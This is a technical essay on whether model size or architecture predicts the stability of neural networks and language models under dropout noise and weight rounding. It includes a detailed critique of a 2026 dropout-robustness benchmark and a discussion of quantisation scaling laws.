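Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, so noise can accumulate over more layers. If each layer adds independent noise of relative size $r$ and nothing damps it, the total after $L$ layers is $r\sqrt{L}$. BERT-large is a third wider than BERT-base but has 24 layers instead of 12, so on this assumption the larger model would be noisier.

Under the same assumption, architecture would predict stability far better than size or loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared two models of similar size and loss, and the one with 48 narrow layers would have 4.6 times as much noise as the one with 6 wide layers.

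But transformers have residual connections, which add each sublayer's output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. A mask on that output disturbs only the addition. If all the additions point in the same direction, the signal grows in proportion to $L$ and the noise only to $\sqrt{L}$, so depth averages the noise out. If the additions are at right angles to each other, both grow as $\sqrt{L}$ and depth makes no difference. With a dropout rate of 0.1, the three assumptions give:

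| Assumption | Relative noise | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise accumulates undamped | $r\sqrt{L}$ | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Residual additions at right angles | $r$ | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Residual additions in the same direction | $r/\sqrt{L}$ | 0.35% | 0.21% |

None of these is a realistic model of BERT. The last two rows do not account for the noise already in the hidden state from which each layer computes its addition. Still, the table shows that which of the two models is more sensitive to noise depends on how the layers combine.

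Research on noisy hardware gives some evidence on whether noise accumulates across layers, though only in fully connected networks. *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks* (2021) finds that noise generally approaches a limit as layers are added, and that it need not accumulate at all if the neurons' activation functions have a slope below one. For example, if each layer halves the noise variance it receives and adds a fixed amount of its own, the total never exceeds twice that amount. But in the small networks of *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026), noise in earlier hidden layers reduced accuracy more than noise in later ones, whereas strong damping would tend to produce the opposite pattern.

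Normalisation divides the hidden state by a measure of its overall size, so it cancels noise that scales every number equally but spreads noise in one dominant number to all the others. At the first position of a text, LLaMA2-13B has two massive activations of about 1,264 and 781, which account for nearly all of the hidden state's size there. If a mask removed the larger one just before normalisation, the normalised values of all the other numbers at that position would nearly double.

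### Training with and without dropout

Dropout during training changes how a network distributes its signals. For a single neuron trained to output $y$ with squared error, the average error over all masks is

$$\left(y-\sum_i a_i\right)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i a_i^2$$

The second term is the variance that the masks cause, so training with dropout penalises that variance directly. For signals with a given total, the penalty is smallest when they are all equal, which is also when averaging works best. Training without dropout applies no such penalty, so the network may come to depend on a few units.

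Real networks have many neurons, and the penalty does not always prevent concentration in them. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in GPT-2, which OpenAI trained with dropout. Rosso and colleagues suggest that extra parameters may also add redundant copies of the same computation, but they too used dropout in the relevant training runs.

The training recipe therefore complicates comparisons between old and new models. Newer models are mostly trained without dropout, so they could be more accurate than BERT or GPT-2 and still change their answers more often under random masks.

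### The universal law of robustness

In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a theorem that links robustness directly to parameter count. It concerns the Lipschitz constant of a model, which is the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. A model with a low Lipschitz constant is smooth, so a small change to the input can't change its output much. For a model $f$ with $N$ parameters that fits $m$ training examples with $d$ numbers each, Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives the law as

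$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{md}{N}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The training labels must contain some random noise, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the model's training error falls below the level of that noise. In other words, the model has partly memorised the noise. To do so smoothly, it needs about $md$ parameters, $d$ times as many as it needs merely to fit the examples. For the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, with 784 pixels each, that is about 47 million parameters, compared with 60,000.

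The theorem's main assumptions are that the output depends smoothly on the parameters, the weights are not extremely large, and the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, and more so in higher dimensions. Normal distributions, for example, satisfy it.

Isoperimetry also explains the factor $d$. To memorise random label errors, a function has to vary along with them, but a smooth function hardly varies from one typical input to another. The probability that any particular function with Lipschitz constant $L$ matches the errors is therefore roughly $e^{-md/L^2}$, if we ignore constants. A model with $N$ parameters can represent about $e^N$ meaningfully different functions. One of them is likely to match only if $N$ is at least about $md/L^2$, and rearranging gives the law.

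Later papers relaxed several of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) extends the law to any bounded inputs, but its main bound loses the factor $d$. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) covers a wider range of loss functions, and Peter covers models with several outputs and some kinds of dependent data. The limit on weight size matters for deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law without such a limit, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with common activation functions such as ReLU.

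Von Berg and colleagues adapted the law to classifiers, whose outputs jump from one label to another and so have no useful Lipschitz constant. They used the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead, and again found that fitting the data closely while keeping this distance large requires about $md$ parameters.

These results all give a minimum number of parameters for robustness, but reaching it does not guarantee robustness. Even within this theory, the benefit of size depends on the kind of model. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. Random-features models were not robust at any number of parameters, while certain networks in the neural tangent kernel regime (where training barely changes the weights) became robust at about $md$ parameters.

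The minimum is also weak in absolute terms. With Peter's explicit constants, which are not optimised, the proven bound for 60,000 examples of 784 numbers exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 50 parameters. The law describes how the required model size grows with the data, but it cannot show that a particular model is too small.

The law probably does not apply to the pretraining of large language models. Von Berg and colleagues write that such models have enough capacity to bring their training loss close to zero. That is hard to reconcile with Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97, which is above the irreducible loss of 1.82. A model whose loss is above the noise level has not memorised the noise, so the law sets no minimum for it. Fine-tuning on a small dataset for several epochs is more likely to meet the law's condition.

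Even where the law applies, it concerns changes to the input, whereas a random mask changes the network. A network can be stable under one kind of change and not the other. Suppose a network's output is $1{,}000(h_1 - h_2)$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are internal units that always equal 1. The output is 0 for every input, so the network's Lipschitz constant is zero, but a mask that removes $h_1$ changes the output to $-1{,}000$. Conversely, the average of 1,000 identical copies of a very steep function hardly changes when a few copies are missing, but it is still very sensitive to its input.

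Von Berg and colleagues give a similar example for weights. A classifier with one weight, $w$, outputs the sign of $w\tanh(x)$. Its decision boundary is the point $x = 0$, so most inputs are far from it and small changes to them do not affect the label. But if $w$ is 0.01 and noise moves it to $-0.01$, every label reverses.

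## The 2026 benchmark that ranked architecture above size

Theory does not settle whether a larger transformer is more stable under dropout, so researchers have to measure it. In March 2026, Caiado and Hahsler tested 19 pretrained models and concluded that dropout robustness depends on architecture and is uncorrelated with scale. Their results show that models of the same size can react very differently to dropout, but the evidence that architecture is the reason is much weaker, partly because some of the most stable and least stable models may never have learned the task.

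### Models, tasks and dropout settings

The 19 models include encoder-only models (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ALBERT) and decoder-only models (GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-Neo). The largest have about 350 million parameters, 1/200 as many as Chinchilla.

Caiado and Hahsler fine-tuned each model once, with random seed 42, to judge whether statements were true or false. Half the statements came from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and half from HellaSwag, in which a model must pick the sensible ending of a short description. They call accuracy on the SQuAD statements "memory" and on the HellaSwag statements "reasoning". These labels are loose, since SQuAD normally tests reading comprehension and HellaSwag requires little logical inference.

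They then tested the models on 200 statements at five dropout settings, with 100 passes per statement. The average accuracy of the 19 models was:

| Dropout in attention | Dropout in feed-forward sublayers | Memory | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 58.8% | 47.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 53.8% | 49.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 53.3% | 49.7% |

At the usual rate of 0.1, the averages fell by less than two points. At 0.6, far above the rates the models' developers used in pretraining, memory accuracy fell almost to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

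The benchmark measures stability by spread, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy over the 100 passes. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the spread was 0.0 percentage points for GPT-Neo-125M and 3.4 for RoBERTa-base. DeBERTa-v3-small, the most accurate model at that rate (79.6 per cent), had a spread of 1.6 points. Caiado and Hahsler note that stability and accuracy were not closely linked.

### The case for architecture

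The best evidence for ranking architecture above size comes from models of similar size. PromptLayer's *roberta-base-squad2* page lists 124 million parameters for a model with the RoBERTa-base design, about the same as GPT-Neo-125M. Yet GPT-Neo's accuracy did not vary at all, while RoBERTa-base had one of the largest spreads in the benchmark.

Models of very different sizes can also have similar spreads. ALBERT-base, whose layers share weights, has 11.68 million parameters, according to Keras' *AlbertBackbone model* page. RoBERTa-base is ten times as large, but its spread was nearly the same. If parameter count determined stability, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa-base should have had similar spreads, and ALBERT's should have differed from both.

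A comparison within the DeBERTa family is also evidence against size as a predictor of stability. DeBERTa-v3-base scored 80.0 per cent without dropout but 70.0 per cent at a dropout rate of 0.1, almost ten points below the smaller DeBERTa-v3-small at the same rate. The two models have the same width, but the base model has twelve layers and the small one has six. If noise accumulates from layer to layer, the deeper model should be less stable. However, the comparison uses only one fine-tuning run per model.

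These comparisons show that parameter count alone does not determine stability, without establishing that architecture does. The comparison of GPT-Neo with RoBERTa-base is also less informative than it looks.

### The maximum possible spread

A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, gives the largest spread that a model can have on this test. Suppose there are $K$ statements, and under random masks the model judges statement $i$ correctly with probability $q_i$. If the errors on different statements are independent, the variance of the accuracy of one pass is

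$$s^2 = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i(1-q_i) \le \frac{1}{4K}$$

The product $q_i(1-q_i)$ has a maximum of one quarter, at $q_i = 0.5$, so the spread $s$ cannot exceed $0.5/\sqrt{K}$, which is 3.5 points for 200 statements. Independence is a reasonable assumption because the usual software draws a separate mask for every statement.

The same formula turns the spread into something easier to interpret. Between two passes, the judgement on statement $i$ changes with probability $2q_i(1-q_i)$, so the expected share of judgements that change is $2Ks^2$:

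| Model | Spread | Judgements that change between two passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.0 points | 0% |
| DeBERTa-v3-small | 1.6 points | 10% |
| RoBERTa-base | 3.4 points | 46% |
| Pure guessing | 3.5 points | 50% |

RoBERTa-base has about twice the spread of DeBERTa-v3-small but changes its answers more than four times as often. The spread also depends on the length of the test, so a spread of 3.4 points here isn't comparable to the same spread on a test of a different length.

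With 100 passes, the standard error of an estimated spread is about 7 per cent of its value. The 95 per cent interval for RoBERTa-base, about 3.0 to 4.0 points, includes the spread expected from pure guessing, as does the interval for a spread of 3.1 points. The models with spreads between 3.1 and 3.4 points also had accuracies near 50 per cent, which is consistent with guessing.

A model may guess because its fine-tuning failed, in which case it would also score about 50 per cent with dropout off, or because it learned the task but lost the ability when the masks were applied. Only the second case would be evidence about stability under dropout. Fine-tuning a model of this kind on a small dataset sometimes fails, but often succeeds with a different random seed. The dataset here was small, with 1,000 statements described in the paper and at most 800 left for training after the 200 used for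 testing.

The limit also clears up the paper's inconsistency about sample size. The abstract refers to evaluations on 1,000 samples, but the test description gives 200. With 1,000 test statements, the spread could not exceed 1.6 points, less than half of RoBERTa-base's spread, so the published spreads make sense only with 200.

### Models with no spread

A spread of zero is just as hard to interpret. A model that always answers "true" has no spread, and it scores 50 per cent if half the statements are true. A model that fails to learn the task can therefore look perfectly stable if its slight preference for one answer always exceeds the noise, or as unstable as possible if its two scores are nearly tied.

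Another possible explanation for GPT-Neo, and a more mundane one, is that dropout was never on. Hugging Face's *GPT-Neo*, a documentation page for the Transformers software library, lists default dropout rates of 0 for the attention, the embeddings and the residual connections. A configuration file on Hugging Face for a classifier built from GPT-Neo-125M has the same three zeros. The current documentation also lists a classifier dropout of 0.1, but Hugging Face's *GPT Neo* page from around version 4.30.0, the version that Caiado and Hahsler used, has no such option. If they left the dropout layers on without raising the rates, no dropout was applied to GPT-Neo.

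They may have set the rates explicitly, but that could fail too, because the names of the settings differ between models. GPT-Neo uses `resid_dropout`, `embed_dropout` and `attention_dropout`. GPT-2 uses `resid_pdrop`, `embd_pdrop` and `attn_pdrop`, all set to 0.1 in Hugging Face's *tiny-GPT2LMHeadModel / config.json*. BERT-type models use different names from both. Code that changed only the BERT settings would leave GPT-Neo's rates at 0, but code that changed the rate of every dropout layer directly would work for all the models.

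GPT-Neo's spread of 0.000 is suspiciously low. Each pass covers 200 statements, so one changed judgement moves its accuracy by half a percentage point. Over 100 passes, a spread that rounds to 0.000 allows about one changed judgement in 20,000. A working classifier usually has at least a few statements close to the boundary between true and false, and active dropout should have changed some of the judgements on those. Inactive dropout, or a model that gave every statement the same answer, would explain the zero more easily than an exceptionally stable architecture.

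ALBERT has the opposite problem, a spread above zero in the setting that was supposed to have no dropout. Hugging Face's *ALBERT* page lists default dropout rates of 0 for the hidden layers and attention, but 0.1 for a separate dropout layer before the classifier, and the ALBERT-base configuration on Hugging Face has the same values. Setting only the hidden and attention rates to 0 would leave that last layer active, so the "deterministic" runs would still vary. This is the most likely explanation, but only the benchmark's code could confirm it.

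If both explanations are right, GPT-Neo had less dropout than the benchmark's labels suggest and ALBERT had more. Differences in how the software stores its settings would then look like differences between architectures.

Caiado and Hahsler also report that the smaller models were perfectly stable. One of the 19, *tiny-gpt2*, is a test model with a 412-kilobyte weight file, according to its Hugging Face page. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 100,000 parameters, far fewer than the paper's stated minimum of about 4 million. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a model of this size has room for only two numbers per token.

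A GPT-2 model with a width of two can hardly do anything. Its last normalisation step subtracts the average of the numbers in the hidden state and divides the result by their standard deviation. With only two numbers, this almost always gives 1 and −1, in one order or the other. For example, 5 and 3 give the same result as 500 and 3. The classifier therefore almost always receives one of the same two inputs, whatever the statement was. Such a model may well be stable, but its stability is not evidence of how size affects models that can do the task.

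### Accuracy losses at the usual rate

According to the abstract, 53 per cent of the models suffer "severe accuracy degradation" at a dropout rate of 0.1. In the body of the paper, 53 per cent is the share of models that did better without dropout by any amount, which is 10 of 19. If dropout were equally likely to help or hurt each model, there would be a 50 per cent chance of at least ten losing accuracy.

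Two of the 19 models were severely damaged, and together they lost more points than the whole group did on net. RoBERTa-SQuAD2 fell from 73.5 to 49.7 per cent and DeBERTa-v3-base from 80.0 to 70.0, a combined loss of 34 points. If memory and reasoning count equally, the 19 models lost an average of 1.4 points each, or about 27 in total. The other 17 must therefore have gained about 0.4 points each on average, which is little or no effect.

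RoBERTa-SQuAD2's loss is far too large to be explained by the choice of the 200 test statements. The paper's claim that task-specialised models lose up to 24 points comes from this result. The model is RoBERTa-base fine-tuned for two epochs on SQuAD 2.0, according to deepset's *roberta-base-squad2* model card. The two models have the same architecture and size, so any difference in stability between them must come from training or chance.

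Caiado and Hahsler suspect that specialised fine-tuning creates finely tuned, non-redundant circuits that random masks break, but they did not look inside the models to check. A simpler explanation is that RoBERTa-SQuAD2 had more accuracy to lose. A spread of 3.4 points is possible only if accuracy lies between about 36 and 64 per cent, so RoBERTa-base was also not far from guessing with dropout on. If it was also guessing with dropout off, it had no accuracy to lose, and the specialised model would seem more fragile only because it had learned the task.

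SQuAD 2.0 contains the questions of the original SQuAD, so deepset may have fine-tuned the specialised model on passages from which Caiado and Hahsler made their memory statements. That could have raised the model's accuracy with dropout off, and therefore the amount it could lose with dropout on.

Such a large loss of accuracy at a dropout rate of 0.1 is odd. RoBERTa's standard fine-tuning settings use the same rate, so the network normally learns its task under masks of this kind. A well-trained model should lose some accuracy when the masks stay on at inference, but a fall to chance level suggests a fault in that run or its evaluation. A few more fine-tuning runs with different seeds would show whether the collapse is typical.

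A loss of accuracy does not by itself show that a model is unsuitable for estimating uncertainty with dropout, although Caiado and Hahsler draw that conclusion. The method could still identify unreliable answers well even if average accuracy fell slightly. To test this, one would check whether the statements on which the passes give different answers are also the ones the model gets wrong.

### Architecture and training recipe

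RoBERTa-SQuAD2 and RoBERTa-base have the same architecture but different training. GPT-Neo and RoBERTa-base differ in both. GPT-Neo is a decoder and RoBERTa an encoder, and they were trained on different text with different objectives. Their default dropout rates also differ, at 0 for GPT-Neo and 0.1 for RoBERTa. Even if the difference in spread is real, comparing these two models doesn't show which of these factors caused it.

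BERT and RoBERTa are more useful for separating the two explanations. They have almost the same architecture apart from RoBERTa's larger vocabulary, but RoBERTa's developers trained it for longer, on more text and with a slightly different objective. Caiado and Hahsler describe base BERT as reasonably stable under dropout, whereas RoBERTa-base had one of the largest spreads. Architecture can hardly explain that difference, but the training recipe or one unlucky fine-tuning run might.

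Whether a model was an encoder or a decoder, the broadest architectural division in the benchmark, made little difference to accuracy at a dropout rate of 0.1. Encoders averaged 78.2 per cent on memory and 49.6 on reasoning, and decoders averaged 82.2 and 47.9. These averages fit the overall figures only if about five of the 19 models are decoders, so one or two decoders could account for even the four-point gap in memory. Caiado and Hahsler had expected the direction of attention to produce different profiles, but found that it did not. They suggested that the tasks and the pretraining objectives mattered more.

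That finding is in tension with their headline, although it concerns accuracy, and architectures could still differ in spread. But "architecture" in this benchmark mostly means the name of a model family, and families can differ in training recipe and software defaults as well as design. The results support the claim that families differ, but not the stronger claim that architecture causes the difference.

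### Memory and reasoning

The paper's other main finding is that dropout damages memory much more than reasoning. Raising the dropout rate from zero to 0.6 throughout the model lowered memory accuracy by 27 points and reasoning accuracy by one. Caiado and Hahsler suggest that dropout masks destroy the precise pattern of activity needed to recall a fact, but leave enough of the distributed, redundant representations used for reasoning.

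The reasoning scores are too low to support this. Guessing between two possible answers gives 50 per cent, and the models averaged 50.8 per cent before any dropout. If 19 models each guessed independently on 100 statements, their average would fall within about two points of 50 per cent in 95 per cent of cases. Since the models as a group did little better than guessing without dropout, dropout couldn't lower their average much. HellaSwag is hard for such models because its makers selected wrong endings that models like BERT mistook for real ones.

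The memory scores have the same floor, and heavy dropout removed 27 of the models' 30 points above chance. Dropout in the feed-forward sublayers alone did nearly as much damage as dropout in both kinds of sublayer (53.8 against 53.3 per cent), but both scores are so close to chance that the table can't show how the two kinds of dropout combine. A milder rate, such as 0.2 or 0.3, would have been more informative.

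A few models could support a proper test. DeBERTa-v3-small had an overall accuracy of 79.6 per cent, whereas a model that guesses on half of the statements would be expected to score only 75 even if it got the other half all correct. If the statements were split equally between memory and reasoning, DeBERTa-v3-small must have judged at least 59 per cent of the reasoning statements correctly with dropout on. Comparing its memory and reasoning scores at each dropout rate would show more about the two abilities than an average dominated by models that guess.

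The paper also gives two different sizes for the effect. The discussion reports losses of 27 points for memory and 1 point for reasoning, consistent with the table, but the conclusion reports 8.7 and 2.3. The conclusion's figures are not averages over all four settings with dropout, which would be 19.1 and 1.8. Memory loses more in both versions, but its loss is about 25 times the reasoning loss in the discussion and 3.8 times in the conclusion. Neither ratio means much, because the reasoning scores began at chance.

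### Size as a predictor

The paper gives no correlation coefficient, regression or complete table of the 19 models to support the word "uncorrelated". Even a coefficient near zero would be weak evidence that there is no correlation. With 19 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it with 80 per cent probability would take about 85 models, and more if models from the same family resemble each other.

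The expected effect of model size on the spread is also small. If noise falls with the fourth root of the parameter count, as simple averaging implies, so does the share of changed answers, as long as the share of close calls stays the same. The spread depends on the square root of the share of changed answers, so it falls only with the eighth root of the parameter count. Ten times as many parameters would reduce it by 25 per cent, and going from 125 to 355 million would reduce it by 12 per cent. Each spread has an estimation error of about 7 per cent, not counting variation between fine-tuning runs, so the benchmark could easily miss an effect of this size.

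A correlation would also miss a nonlinear relationship. The abstract describes smaller models as perfectly stable and medium-sized ones as volatile. If the largest models were stable too, the correlation could be zero even though size predicted stability fairly well. This pattern may not be real, given the tiny GPT-2 and the models that seem to guess, but reporting it is hard to reconcile with claiming that size is irrelevant.

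*The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) examined size and architecture as predictors of robustness in nine much newer language models. Its robustness score, from a test that includes fabricated information, correlated at 0.083 with the logarithm of parameter count and 0.153 with architecture type, and neither correlation was statistically significant. The test disturbs the conversation rather than the network, so it does not measure stability under random inference. The comparison is still useful because architecture did not clearly predict the score better than size did.

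With nine models, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation with size runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the data are consistent with a strong relationship in either direction. The parameter counts are also uncertain. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* lists GPT-5 at 175 billion and o4-mini at 25 billion, but OpenAI has not published either figure. The paper cautions that its sample can reveal only large effects and recommends comparing different sizes within the same family.

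### Requirements for a fair comparison

Comparing architecture with size is harder than testing either alone, because a model's size is one number, while its family is a label with many possible values. If a researcher sorts 19 models into eight families and uses the family averages to explain the spreads, even meaningless labels would explain 39 per cent of the variance on average, because eight averages can fit a lot of noise. A straight line fitted to size would explain under 6 per cent on average if there were no real trend. Architecture would therefore seem the better predictor even if neither had any effect.

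A better approach is to estimate both effects together, with several sizes in each family:

$$\log c = \mu_f + \beta \log N + \varepsilon$$

Here $c$ is the share of answers that change between two passes, $N$ is the parameter count, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. The constant $\mu_f$ differs between families, while $\beta$ measures how stability changes with size within a family. A clearly negative $\beta$ would mean larger models are more stable, however much the families differ. If $\beta$ varied between families, architecture or training would affect how much stability improves with size.

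The family constant still combines architecture and training recipe. Separating them requires training different architectures with the same recipe, as Tay and colleagues did for loss, and training one architecture with several recipes. Varying the training dropout rate would be a good start, because there is a clear theoretical reason to expect an effect.

Each model also needs several fine-tuning runs. Suppose model A's spread is truly one point lower than model B's, but each model's spread varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. With one run each, B would look more stable 24 per cent of the time. Averaging over five runs would reduce this to 6 per cent.

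The comparison should include only models that, without dropout, do clearly better than guessing. The experimenter should check that dropout is on by running two passes on the same statement, which should give slightly different scores even if they give the same answer. The scores also measure noise more sensitively than the answers do, because they show how far the margin moved even when the answer doesn't change.

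Caiado and Hahsler acknowledge that they used only 1,000 statements from two datasets and tested only two-way classification. They suspect that generating text might give different results because it requires many consecutive steps. They also lacked the resources to test models above 345 million parameters. In their discussion, they leave open whether models with more than a billion parameters develop enough redundant circuits to resist dropout. This is much more cautious than the abstract's claim that robustness is uncorrelated with scale.

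## Experiments that vary model size and add noise

One way to test the effect of size is to build the same kind of network in several sizes, add the same noise to each and measure the result on a continuous scale. Rosso and colleagues did roughly this with image classifiers, using Monte Carlo dropout as the noise and recording how much the outputs varied between passes.

### Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

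Their measure starts from entropy, which is zero when a model gives one answer a probability of 100 per cent and highest when all answers have the same probability. For answers with probabilities $p_c$, the entropy is $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$. If $K$ passes produce the predictions $p_1, \dots, p_K$, then

$$\text{TU} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\right), \qquad \text{AU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k), \qquad \text{EU} = \text{TU} - \text{AU}$$

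Total uncertainty (TU) is the entropy of the average prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is the average entropy of the individual passes and is supposed to reflect ambiguity in the data. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is TU minus AU, and it is zero only when all the passes give the same probabilities. Rosso and colleagues acknowledge that critics doubt whether AU and EU separate this neatly in deep networks.

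Here are the values for four pairs of passes on a yes-or-no question:

| Probability of "yes" in the two passes | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | Yes |
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.000 | No (tied both times) |
| 95% and 65% | 0.500 | 0.423 | 0.077 | No |
| 51% and 49% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.000 | Yes |

Epistemic uncertainty measures how much the probabilities vary between passes, whether or not the answer changes. If two passes give "yes" probabilities of 95 and 65 per cent, the probabilities differ noticeably but the answer is "yes" both times. At 51 and 49 per cent, they barely differ but the answer changes. Lower epistemic uncertainty over a whole test usually means fewer changed answers, but the two may fall at different rates. For small variations and two possible answers, epistemic uncertainty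 is about $\text{Var}(p)/(2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}))$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability, so halving the size of the variations cuts it to about a quarter.

### Image classifiers of different sizes

Rosso and colleagues trained four ResNets, which are convolutional networks with residual connections, on the image dataset CIFAR-10. The networks have 18 to 152 layers and 11.7 to 60.2 million parameters. With a dropout rate of 0.5, epistemic uncertainty stayed roughly constant as network size increased.

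Epistemic uncertainty fell with size in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of square patches, much as a language model processes tokens. It declined as a power of the parameter count, with an exponent below 0.2 in magnitude. Since $10^{-0.2}$ is 0.63, a model with ten times as many parameters has at most 37 per cent less epistemic uncertainty, and its probabilities move at most 21 per cent less. If noise averaged out perfectly as networks widened, the exponent would be −0.5 and uncertainty would fall by 68 per cent.

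Neither comparison isolates size very well. The ResNets differ mainly in depth, and Rosso and colleagues call that experiment preliminary. They varied transformer size by combining two patch sizes, two depths and three numbers of attention heads (the parallel units of an attention sublayer), so the parameter count and the design changed together.

The flat result for ResNets also depends on the method used to generate the random passes. Rosso and colleagues trained the same four designs with IVON, an algorithm that learns a range of plausible values for each weight and draws from that range at inference. Epistemic uncertainty then rose with model size. They had expected this and suspect that the limitations of dropout hid the rise. However, they trained the IVON networks for 200 epochs and the dropout networks for 400.

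Rosso and colleagues attribute the flat curve to redundancy. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, reorders the weights but doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of ten neurons has 3.6 million possible orderings, and wider layers have far more. They cite earlier studies which found that paths of low loss connect these equivalent solutions. Extra parameters may therefore add copies of one solution rather than new solutions, so different dropout masks would select networks that behave alike.

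Such agreement is good for stability but can make dropout useless for estimating uncertainty. If a network assigns 99 per cent probability to the same wrong answer under every mask, its estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero and the user gets no warning. A low estimate may mean that the data determine the answer, or that the masked networks are too similar to disagree. An average over the whole test set does not distinguish between these cases.

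The training recipe can change the direction of a trend. Epistemic uncertainty usually fell as Rosso and colleagues enlarged the training set, but it rose when they trained ResNets with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that favours weights around which the loss is fairly flat. Power laws appear in most of their experiments, but they conclude that the exponents vary unpredictably with design choices.

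Their language experiments varied the amount of data, not model size. They trained a GPT-2 model with two layers and a width of 128 to add numbers modulo 97, and its epistemic uncertainty under dropout fell as the training set covered more of the possible sums. They also fine-tuned Phi-2, a much larger pretrained model, on growing datasets. Its uncertainty, estimated without dropout, stayed flat, probably because the fine-tuning data was tiny compared with the pretraining data.

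### Rounded weights

The best evidence on language models of different sizes comes from quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. Four bits allow 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 is rounded to 0.2. This disturbance isn't random, because the same weights always round to the same values. A rounded model can therefore repeat its answers exactly, so these experiments measure robustness to rounding, not stability.

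The two are still related. If every weight receives independent noise with a small variance $\sigma^2$, the loss of a well-trained network rises on average by about

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}$$

The sum measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the trained weights. Rounding errors often behave much like random noise, so a network whose loss curves sharply is likely to be sensitive to both. Removing one bit doubles the distance between the allowed values, which quadruples the variance of the rounding error and should roughly quadruple the rise in loss.

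Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, pretrained transformers with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then rounded their weights. They described the damage as

$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{0.51}}{N^{0.34}}\,e^{-P/0.59}$$

where $N$ is the parameter count, $D$ the number of training tokens and $P$ the number of bits per weight. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) covers larger models. It uses more than 1,500 rounded checkpoints from the Pythia family, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and up to 206 billion training tokens, and arrives at

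$$\delta = 0.017\,\frac{D^{0.525}}{N^{0.226}\,P^{5.50}}$$

The two formulas treat bits differently but have similar consequences:

| Change | Damage, Kumar and colleagues | Damage, *Low-Bit Quantization* |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters, same tokens | × 0.45 | × 0.59 |
| Ten times the tokens, same parameters | × 3.2 | × 3.4 |
| Ten times both | × 1.5 | × 2.0 |
| 3 bits instead of 4 | × 5.4 | × 4.9 |

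With the amount of training data fixed, larger models are more robust to rounding. But Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing parameters and tokens together. Doing so lowers the loss, yet rounding degrades the larger model at least as much as the smaller one, so the lower loss predicted by a scaling law does not indicate greater robustness here.

How much worse the larger model becomes is less certain. Kumar and colleagues consider their exponents for data and size similar, and say the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter. If the exponents were equal, increasing both data and size by the same factor would leave the damage unchanged. Their largest model is only seven times the size of their smallest, and they warn that the trends matter more than the fitted constants. But neither formula suggests that damage falls when parameters and data grow at the same rate.

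The number of training tokens per parameter also varies widely between models. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. According to the exponent of Kumar and colleagues, a hundredfold increase in tokens multiplies the damage from rounding by about ten. Two models with 8 billion parameters could therefore differ far more in robustness to rounding than two models from one family that differ tenfold in size.

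Extra training can even make a rounded model worse. Each additional token lowers the loss before rounding by less, while the damage from rounding keeps growing. Beyond a critical number of tokens, the damage grows faster than the loss before rounding falls. With the constants of Kumar and colleagues, this number grows roughly as $N^{0.34}$, so a model ten times as large could use only 2.2 times as many tokens before reaching it. At 8 bits the critical number is unrealistically high, but for models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, the effect becomes noticeable at about 5 bits and dominant below that.

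Extrapolating to very large models is risky. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* estimates that 4-bit rounding would raise the loss of a model with 405 billion parameters by 0.2 after training on nearly 50 trillion tokens, but the paper's combined formula gives about 22 trillion. Both figures are far outside the range of the data, and they differ by more than a factor of two, which shows how little the fit constrains such predictions.

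These laws also do not show how architectures compare. Kumar and colleagues deliberately used a single design. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* reports that a formula of the same form also fits the Llama, Qwen and Spectra model families, but those families differ in training as well as design.

### The learning-rate objection

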